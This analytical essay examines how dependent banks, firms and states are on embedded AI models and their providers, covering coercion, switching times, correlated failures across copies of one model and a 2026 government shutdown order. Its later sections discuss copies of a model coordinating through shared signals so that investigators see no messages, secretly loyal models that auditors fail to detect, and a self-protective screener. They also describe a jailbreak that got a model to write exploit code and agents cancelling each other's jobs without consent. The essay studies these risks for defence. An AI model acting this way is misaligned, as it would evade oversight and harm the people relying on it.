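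A target can give in to a supplier's demand and use the time to build a replacement. Suppose the replacement takes 80 days to build and each day without supply would cost the target 1 unit. The target might pay a demand of 50 and start building immediately. After 40 days, the supplier could get at most 40 from a new demand, and after 80 days nothing. A supplier that expects this has a reason to demand that the target stop building. In the model of economic coercion by Clayton and colleagues, the dominant state does something similar by pressing foreign firms to use less of their home alternative, which keeps that alternative weak.

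The same model assumes that a country can't build a new financial system after a cut-off, at least not in the medium run, so it has to start beforehand, and Russia had eight years to prepare before it was cut off.

### Russia's payment systems

Russia began preparing after it seized Crimea in early 2014. That June, it set up a company, NSPK, to process domestic card payments (Daniel 2022). The central bank also created SPFS, a messaging system that does the same job as Swift, and in 2015 Russia launched its own payment card, Mir.

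Mir could spread without winning over every customer because employers in Russia generally choose their workers' bank cards, and Mir was standard for pensioners and public employees (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, cards with their logos kept working inside Russia because NSPK already processed the payments. By the end of 2023, Mir accounted for 56.0% of domestic card transactions, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System*. BTW Media, quoting the central bank, reports 493.9 million Mir cards in April 2026, more than three per inhabitant.

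The escape mostly failed outside Russia. In 2021 Mir offered full service only in Armenia and two Russian-backed regions of Georgia. Several Turkish banks that had accepted Mir stopped in September 2022, after the United States warned them of possible sanctions.

It is harder to judge how well SPFS replaced Swift. The Bank of Russia says that SPFS, which foreign institutions can join, made the disconnection less painful for Russian banks. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025) cites Ukraine's foreign intelligence service as reporting that Russian Swift traffic fell by 55.5% in 2022, to 70 million messages, and reached 18 million in 2024. Both sources are parties to the war. The drop in traffic also doesn't show how many payments moved to other channels and how many never happened.

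Russia has looked for partners in a similar position. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Russia planned to link SPFS with Iran's equivalent, SEPAM, and that Iran claims the connection works. Such a link helps Russia trade with Iran, but it doesn't help a Russian importer pay a German factory.

European governments had much more economic weight than Russia, but their attempt at rerouting did worse. In January 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom created INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money through channels exposed to American sanctions. It completed a single transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. A new route is of little use if the controller can punish everyone who takes it, and European companies with American customers weren't willing to risk losing those customers to do business in Iran.

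### Building a substitute and switching to it

The American military runs the satellite navigation system GPS. Anyone can use its signals for free, but the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. The European Union approved development of its own system, Galileo, in 2002. Galileo cost roughly €10 billion and began offering services in December 2016. China started work on BeiDou in 1994, had regional coverage by 2012 and completed a global system in 2020. Press estimates put its cost at around $10 billion.

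Europe and China needed between 14 and 26 years to build full alternatives to GPS. But once the satellites were up, switching took almost no time, because an ordinary phone can receive several systems at once. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices used GPS. Europe and China could stop depending on GPS even while it stayed on the market.

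Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks took years, almost entirely because carriers were slow to switch. They could have bought from Ericsson or Nokia all along. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the Chinese equipment was a threat, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts this in the foreword to a report on Chinese AI models, published jointly with the House Select Committee on China. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment, but approved the last $3 billion or so only in December 2024.

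These cases suggest separating the time it takes to build an alternative from the time it takes to switch to it. Europe had to wait for Galileo's satellites but could then switch at once, while the rural carriers had other suppliers from the start and still took more than a decade to switch.

### Chinese chipmaking under American controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. China has tried several ways around the restrictions at once. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese chip firms had responded by increasing their own research and development. Others have found other routes to the technology, both legal and illegal, which the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of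 AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes. The Chinese government is also paying for a separate supply chain, and in May 2024 it set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

China has made progress, but slowly. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose main chip came from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which used a process that TSMC in Taiwan had brought into mass production about five years earlier. Catching up further is difficult without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes but the Dutch government does not let it sell to China.

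The controls have been less successful, however, at their intended purpose of holding back Chinese AI. A US government commission found that China could innovate "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", The News reports. Mahmood (2026), testifying to Congress, cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. American agencies also believe that six leading Chinese developers trained their models on huge numbers of answers from American models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If so, copying American models was one way they got around a shortage of chips.

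The US government loosened the controls in December 2025 and allowed exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip. Several months earlier, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had argued for selling China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Whether or not this argument explains the decision, it is a reason for a controller to limit its restrictions.

### Why a controller may gain by promising restraint

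Suppose a country gets 100 a year from a foreign payment network. A home system would be worth 60 a year if all the country's banks used it, but only 40 if most of them used the foreign network. Once the country has joined the foreign network, the network's controller can demand up to 60 a year, leaving the country with 40. A government that foresees this will keep its banks on the home system and get 60, and the controller will get nothing.

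If the controller can bind itself to take no more than 20, the country joins and keeps 80. Both are better off, so the dominant state in the model by Clayton and colleagues gains by promising restraint. Without such a promise, exit is complete. Clayton and colleagues call this an extreme outcome of a simplified model, but they expect the same tendency in richer ones.

Each departure also makes the network less valuable to those who stay. Imagine a network of ten countries that gives each country 10 a year for every member, or 100 per country. The controller takes 30 from each, leaving it 70, while a domestic system would give it 60. If two nervous members leave, each of the other eight gets 80 and keeps 50 after paying the controller, so it does better by leaving too. All ten then end up with 60 instead of 70, and the controller loses the 300 a year it was collecting. The controller could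 keep the remaining eight by quickly cutting its demand below 20 per country.

Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". A government that leaves protects itself but ignores the harm its departure does to the others. In their basic model, every country would do better in a world with no coercion and no defences against it. The United States has also used the loop to its advantage. When it persuaded some European governments to give up Huawei's 5G equipment, the technology became less attractive to countries that it could not pressure directly.

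The loop is probably weaker for most AI services than for payment networks, because AI services depend less on who else uses them, though the shared screener would lose F's data if F left. Building separate systems would also duplicate enormous costs. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country took three years to match today's leading models, matching the newest ones would by then cost about 8 to 43 times as much.

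An AI provider also has trouble convincing customers that it will show restraint. It can promise stable prices and years of notice, but its government can overrule those promises. When Anthropic withdrew two models on government orders in June 2026, customers abroad had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access with the governments that control the providers.

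### How quickly can a customer replace an AI model?

Rival models already exist for most uses of AI, so leaving a provider usually takes only as long as the switch itself. In June 2026 the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, and its chief executive said this saved millions of dollars and improved many of its core uses. *Chinesische große Sprachmodelle erobern internationale Unternehmen* (王, 2026), which reports the move, appeared on a Chinese state website that had good reason to choose a flattering example. The delivery company DoorDash uses a Chinese model for simpler work and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) thought companies were more likely to mix models this way than to switch entirely. A company that already sends work to two models, through its own software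 or a routing service, can shift more of it to either by changing a setting.

A downloaded model can also serve as a fallback that nobody abroad can switch off, but it needs hardware to run on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, a common size for an AI server. A bank that has never rented or bought such machines could not start using K3 the same afternoon.

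The fallback may also be less capable. In the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 recent software flaws, while the best closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. This gap can close quickly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found by September that a newer downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as one that American developers had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier.

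Being able to switch to a somewhat worse model still weakens a threat considerably. If the target in the earlier example can switch in a day and then loses 0.1 a day from lower quality, its losses take more than a year to reach 50. It would give in to the demand only if it expected the quality gap to last that long, or if its work needed the very best model.

Most countries would be replacing one foreign model with another, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading systems. Downloadable models come largely from China. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A European bank that switched from an American provider to a downloadable Chinese model would depend on the Chinese developer for future versions,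 but not for the copy it already had.

### Would removing Chinese models take years?

The two Republican committee chairs behind the November 2026 report fear that Chinese AI will be hard to remove, as Huawei's technology was. According to Smalley's (2026) summary in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they warn that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But in the foreword, "years" and "billions" refer to earlier technologies such as Huawei's, while replacing AI models "can take months of work".

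The companies' own estimates are shorter still for most uses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each. DoorDash thought replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. It had an interest in telling Congress that it could switch easily, and nobody has tested its estimate.

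A whole country could still need years, because it would first have to find out where the models are used. Airbnb knows that it runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. But customers of the coding tool Cursor learned that its main model was built on a Chinese one only after an independent developer worked it out. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would shorten the search.

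The threat also differs from a Swift cut-off because a Chinese developer can't disable a model that Airbnb runs on servers in the United States. It can refuse to supply the next version or demand a licence fee for it, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The damage would start at nothing and grow as the old copy fell behind, so Airbnb would have time to look for a replacement. The American government is the party most likely to force a sudden removal.

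### Do lost skills and stored context lengthen the wait?

Companies may find AI harder to leave the longer they use it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The fall is consistent with people losing skills they stop practising, though other changes at the centres could explain some of it.

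Staff numbers matter as well as skill. Suppose an AI agent takes over the work of the six banks' 500 fraud investigators, and the banks stop replacing the 15% who leave each year. If the banks can train 25 people a month, they could make up the shortfall of 75 after one year in three months. After five years they would be 278 short and would need about eleven months.

But F needs those investigators only if it wants to stop using AI. If a rival's agent can do the job, F can switch providers without any investigators. A bank that has lost these skills therefore depends on AI in general, but a single provider gains much power over it only if no other provider is good enough or all of them are unavailable at once.

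Stored context can tie a customer to one provider. An agent that has worked at F for three years may have thousands of notes on which customers send odd but harmless payments. If F keeps these notes as ordinary text, a new model can read them in hours. If they are stored in a memory system that only the provider can open, F has to rebuild them from experience. A company that has trained a model on its own cases, as Airbnb has, can reuse the cases but has to repeat the training and testing on the new model.

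AI also shortens some of this work, because coding agents can rewrite the connections between a bank's systems and a new model. So it is unclear whether replacement times are rising overall. DoorDash's six months is only one company's guess. F could estimate its own replacement time by running on a rival screener for one weekend each year. If the changeover took two days of preparation the first time and nine the next, F would know it was becoming more dependent, even if its contract had not changed.

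## Does one model deployed at many hubs act as a single power?

A bank's backup payment screener may fail when the main one does if both products contain the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many companies adapt for their own uses. Even if different companies own the two screeners, both started from the same weights, so they may share blind spots. If both suppliers install the model developer's updates, a bad update affects both.

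The network measures for the six banks don't capture this. Connecting every bank to a second screener cut the first one's betweenness from 14 to 7. But if one model runs both screeners and its copies behave as a single actor, all the shortest routes between the fourteen pairs pass through that actor, and its betweenness is 14. Similarly, if a bank divides its screening equally among three suppliers that all use the same model, it depends on that model for all of its screening, even though each supplier does only a third.

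### A backup with the same fault

Suppose three suppliers each fail on 5% of days. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.0125% of days (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or about once in 22 years. If a shared model causes all the failures, all three fail together on 5% of days, or about 18 days a year, which is 400 times as often.

Suppliers that share only some causes of failure are still much more likely to fail together. If the shared model fails on 1% of days, and each supplier's own faults raise its total to 5%, all three suppliers fail together on about 1% of days, 80 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth supplier that uses the same model would hardly lower that 1%.

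Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured shared failure in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent failures would produce. In the example with three suppliers, this ratio is 400. In their experiments, models trained on exactly the same data generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples from the same population, although the two groups were almost equally accurate.

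Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In one test, models judged from photographs whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on a shared foundation model had a lower ratio than models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The ratio tended to be higher when the researchers added a simple classifier to an unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the whole model. Two screeners built on one model could therefore fail at different times if their makers had retrained it heavily, though the foundation models in these tests were tiny by today's standards.

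A shared algorithm can also do harm without malfunctioning. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms take turns hiring one candidate each. Each firm can use its own assessors or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose two firms each hire, in turn, one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. Human assessors rank the best candidate first 60% of the time and an algorithm does so 70% of the time, but neither can tell anything else about the candidates. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, their two hires are worth an average total of about 11.4, compared with 11.6 if both use their own assessors. When the algorithm misses the best candidate, the second firm has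 no independent assessment that might correct the mistake.

Raghavan has since questioned some of the wider fears about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick analogy with single-crop farming should not convince anyone, and they doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. That finding may not apply to payments, because they stop if every screener fails at once, while most jobs still get filled when firms make the same hiring mistakes.

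### How different are different models?

F could choose a second screener built on another company's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety this provides. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, though, because people and models both find some wrong answers more tempting than others.

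Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A bank therefore can't always tell from the brand whether its backup model makes different errors.

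A standard formula converts the correlation between errors, ρ, into the number of independent models that would be equally useful:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones. The table applies the formula to results from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) and from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

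| Source | What was combined | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models from three companies | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* | 10 copies of one model | Forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 answers from different small models | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.65 |

Spiro's figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. If two forecasters both give an event a 60% chance, they are off in the same direction whatever happens, even if 60% was the best possible estimate. None of these tasks is fraud screening, so the numbers don't measure how often two screeners would wrongly hold the same payment.

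In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between a share's price and its true value could explain, and compared what was left. If N models have leftover trades with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. For these models the second part was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. But with only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

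Financial regulators have worried about shared models for several years. Bommasani and colleagues note that Gary Gensler raised the concern when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that backups, monitoring and the ability to reverse actions reduce only each system's own risk, and that the shared risk remains until somebody changes the structure that creates it. The paper uses mathematical models, and its numbers are only illustrative.

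Models can also share weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), this risks passing the larger model's flaws on to every model trained on its answers. If Chinese developers trained their models on American models' answers, as American agencies believe, a Chinese fallback might be vulnerable to some of the same attacks as the American model it replaced.

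### Acting alike without acting together

Copies of a model can make the same choice at the same time without cooperating, and this may even work against them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had groups of 16 AI agents send jobs to two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B could take two. In one version, each agent could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

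In another version, nine agents had one round left, and all received the same evidence that A had recovered from a failure. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A in every group. Each group completed six jobs and left B unused. The agents' behaviour was almost perfectly correlated, but a group with a plan would have sent two of them to B and completed eight jobs.

Outsiders can exploit this similarity. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which copies of one model traded a share. The copies normally kept the price closer to the share's true value than random traders did. The researchers then showed every copy comments claiming that the share was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline. Whoever supplies information to many copies may therefore be able to push them all in one direction,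 even if the copies have no aims of their own.

The copies themselves would act as a single power only if they had a common aim, a way to recognise one another, and a shared signal or plan. They would also have to avoid notice for as long as somebody could shut them down.

Copies of the same model do not necessarily share an aim. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each worked for a different user but shared a resource, such as a computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, such teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single agent served everyone. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back one another's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Six copies of a screener working for six banks might likewise each favour its own bank. But the experiments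 gave the agents conflicting tasks, so the results can't rule out that training instilled a common aim in every copy.

Even copies with the same assignment can lose sight of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one copy manage eight others in writing a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team had to catch nearly all cases while keeping costs low, and it could not fully do both. Programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single copy. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview teams were only 3 points worse on safety than a single copy.

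Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each copy stuck to its own part, and the teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. The most reliable remedy was making one copy responsible for safety and having the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the experiments on shared computing budgets, teams of four or eight agents did better than the single coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value.

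Copies with a harmful aim would probably have similar trouble organising themselves, but the remedies suggest that a single well-placed organiser could help them a great deal.

Copies of a model may find it hard to recognise one another in practice. A screener at C sees a payment from D, but the payment doesn't show which model checked it at D. Copies could coordinate without recognising one another if each worked out what an identical system would do with the same information. This reasoning would have helped in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, since an agent that expected the other eight to choose A should have tried B. All five models tested left some capacity unused, so they did not reliably reason this way, at least when each agent was told only to complete its own job.

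Coordinating through a shared signal looks easier. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread themselves across the two servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. Copies in different banks could use a date or a phrase in the news as a signal, without sending each other any messages that investigators could find.

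Direct communication may add less than expected. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues found that for four of the five models, teams without a messaging channel matched or beat teams with one, though all the agents could read shared notes. But in the test with the computing budget, teams without the channel failed almost completely.

As a model spreads to more hubs, a change in its behavior becomes easier to detect, provided someone compares the copies. Suppose six banks each run a copy of the payment screener, and each makes 50 payments a month to the same small company. The copies normally hold 1% of these payments by mistake, but the rate rises to 5%. A bank that investigates after three holds in a month will have a false alarm in just over 1% of normal months and a 46% chance of detecting the change in the first month. If the banks pool their records and investigate after eight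 holds, the false alarm rate is about the same, but the chance of detecting the change in the first month rises to 98%.

A bank that uses one AI model to check another may miss errors that both make. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The overrating was especially noticeable for models from the grader's own company. A bank that audited its screening model with another copy of the same model would therefore have a poor check on it, even if neither copy intended to deceive.

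### One update for every customer

The provider already has what the copies would need to act together. It has a single management that can choose an aim, it knows which customers use its hosted models, and it can change those models at any time. Routine updates also give it a good reason to change them all at once. If an update made every copy slightly more likely to flag payments to a rival firm, the banks would probably mistake the extra delays for an ordinary side effect.

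The government with authority over the provider can use the same control, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

Controlling many deployments together can give more power than the sum of what each would give alone. Suppose one model runs F's screener, its backup screener and the assistant that writes reports for F's board. If a different model wrote the reports, they might show that the screener was holding too many payments. With the same model in all three places, F would lose three checks on the provider at once.

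An update does not always reach every copy of a model. Suppose a model runs at 40 hubs. Twenty install updates automatically, twelve test each update for a month first, and eight run downloaded copies that the provider can't change. A harmful update would affect 20 hubs on the first day. If each of the twelve hubs that test updates independently has a 10% chance of finding the fault, there is a 72% chance that at least one finds it and can warn the others before they install it.

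Whether the provider acts as a single power depends partly on how its customers handle updates. Thapa and colleagues list control of updates among the main defences for critical infrastructure. But delaying an update that fixes a known flaw leaves the flaw in place for longer. Each supplier's own instructions and filters also change how the model behaves, so an update that made one screener hold more payments might have little effect on another.

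### Hidden loyalties

Someone could also build a common aim into a model before deployment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that made the model. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds employees with legitimate access, who might be working for a foreign intelligence service or have a grudge. It also suggests that executives might be especially tempted during a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

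Tom Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that secret loyalties are a major risk factor for AI-enabled coups. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. If armies and government offices relied on AI models that were secretly loyal to one leader, that leader would need far fewer human helpers. Davidson and co-authors also worry that these models could pass their loyalty on to later models they help build.

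A hidden loyalty to a principal would remove most of the obstacles to coordination. The copies would not have to recognise or contact one another, because each could serve the principal on its own. A copy that screens payments could delay those to the principal's opponents, while a copy that assists a ministry could leave their proposals off a shortlist. The principal could be one person at the provider whose colleagues did not know about the loyalty, so the company would not really control its own position.

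Small-scale experiments suggest that secret loyalties can be hard to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour a principal under specific conditions. With a realistic level of access, auditors who could only question the models and observe their behaviour could not tell them from normal ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. The loyalties were narrow, though, and auditors who can examine a model's weights or training data may do better.

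In a milder real case, a deployed xAI model looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended result of information the model had about its own origins. If this explanation is right, a model can come to favour somebody without anyone deliberately making it loyal.

Training could also give every copy the self-protective tendency of the hypothetical flawed screener, and each copy could act on it separately, as it would for a human principal. The experiments on planted loyalties show that a model can hide such a tendency from questioners, but they don't measure how likely ordinary training is to produce one. If a provider discovered such a tendency, it could correct its hosted models with one update, but downloaded copies would keep the tendency until their users replaced them.

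## Which side depends more, the embedded AI or the infrastructure it runs on?

Bank F needs its payment screener, but the screener also depends on others for things like electricity, computers and permission to see F's payments. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a way to compare how much each side depends on the other. In his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

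In the earlier example, the screener's price is 20. If F gave it up, F would lose 50, while the provider would lose only its fee of 20. This is asymmetric interdependence, in which each side needs the other but one would lose more if the relation ended. If the provider raised the price to 35, each side would stand to lose 35, so the provider would earn more but would no longer have less to lose than F.

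In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye divided dependence into sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much and how soon a party suffers before it responds. Vulnerability is how much it still loses after adapting as well as it can. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to its own oil at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

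Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability mattered more for power. That seems right for disputes that last years, but a bank that can't make payments may lose its customers before it can adapt. They also warned that the side with less to lose doesn't always win, since the other side may care more about the outcome.

### What each side would lose

The table compares what an AI system such as the screener needs with what its users would lose without it. Most of the times listed are rough estimates.

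| Side | What it needs | When the loss takes effect | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Access keys at the banks | Seconds | Minutes, if the banks agree |
| AI system | A data centre to run in | Seconds | Minutes with a prepared second site, weeks or months without |
| AI system | Electricity | Hours or days, once backup power runs out | Years for a large new grid connection |
| AI system | Legal permission | Hours | 18 days in June 2026 |
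| AI system | New chips | Months or years, since installed chips keep working | Years |
| Users | Help with drafting or coding | Minutes | About a day to switch, weeks to adjust |
| Users | A model inside a larger product | Minutes | Up to six months, by DoorDash's estimate |
| Users | Fraud screening, with a tested standby | Seconds | Hours |
| Users | Fraud screening, with no standby | Seconds | Months |

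Chipmaking has the fewest suppliers of any part of the AI supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* measures each layer's concentration with the index that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of leading models scores about 1,150, equivalent to a market of about nine equal firms.

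But this index doesn't measure how quickly a cut-off would hurt. If the only maker of those machines stopped selling them tomorrow, the screener would go on checking payments with the chips it already has, though its provider would have trouble training its next model or growing. Anyone who wanted to stop the screener this week would have to cut its power, shut its data centre, or revoke its access keys or legal permission.

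Electricity is hard to replace at large scale because it has to reach a particular place. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how data centres helped use up grid capacity in West London, where some housing developers heard they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, data centres grew from 5% of national electricity demand in 2015 to 22% in 2024. The Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand. This protects the grid, but a data centre with its own generators would also be harder for the grid operator to switch off.

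Providers depend heavily on the companies that host their models. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic would take about 13 years to earn that much, though its revenue has been growing quickly. These commitments also make the hosts dependent on Anthropic, since a company that builds data centres for it may struggle to find another tenant of that size.

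### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

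Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday. One of Cai and Haslett's sources said Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon was one of Anthropic's main investors and also supplied it with computing power.

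Anthropic had about a day of informal warning, and its customers had none. Accounts of the company's notice seem to conflict mostly because they describe different steps. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On Friday afternoon the White House gave the company 90 minutes to disable both models, according to the Miami Herald, which cites Axios. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the formal letter came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern.

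The licence requirement took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) dates the shutdown to the following day, but *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported shortly after midnight that it had happened late on Friday.

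The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later tested eight other models, including a Chinese one and several of its own older ones, and all eight could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the order denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

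### Was it legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company by letter, without first consulting the public, that it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

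Neither provision fits easily. The second concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer; the model stays on the provider's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

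The government's best reply is probably that a rival could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote that before Bloomberg published the letter.

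A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Who got the models back

Access returned in stages.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
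| 26 June | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign staff | No customers |
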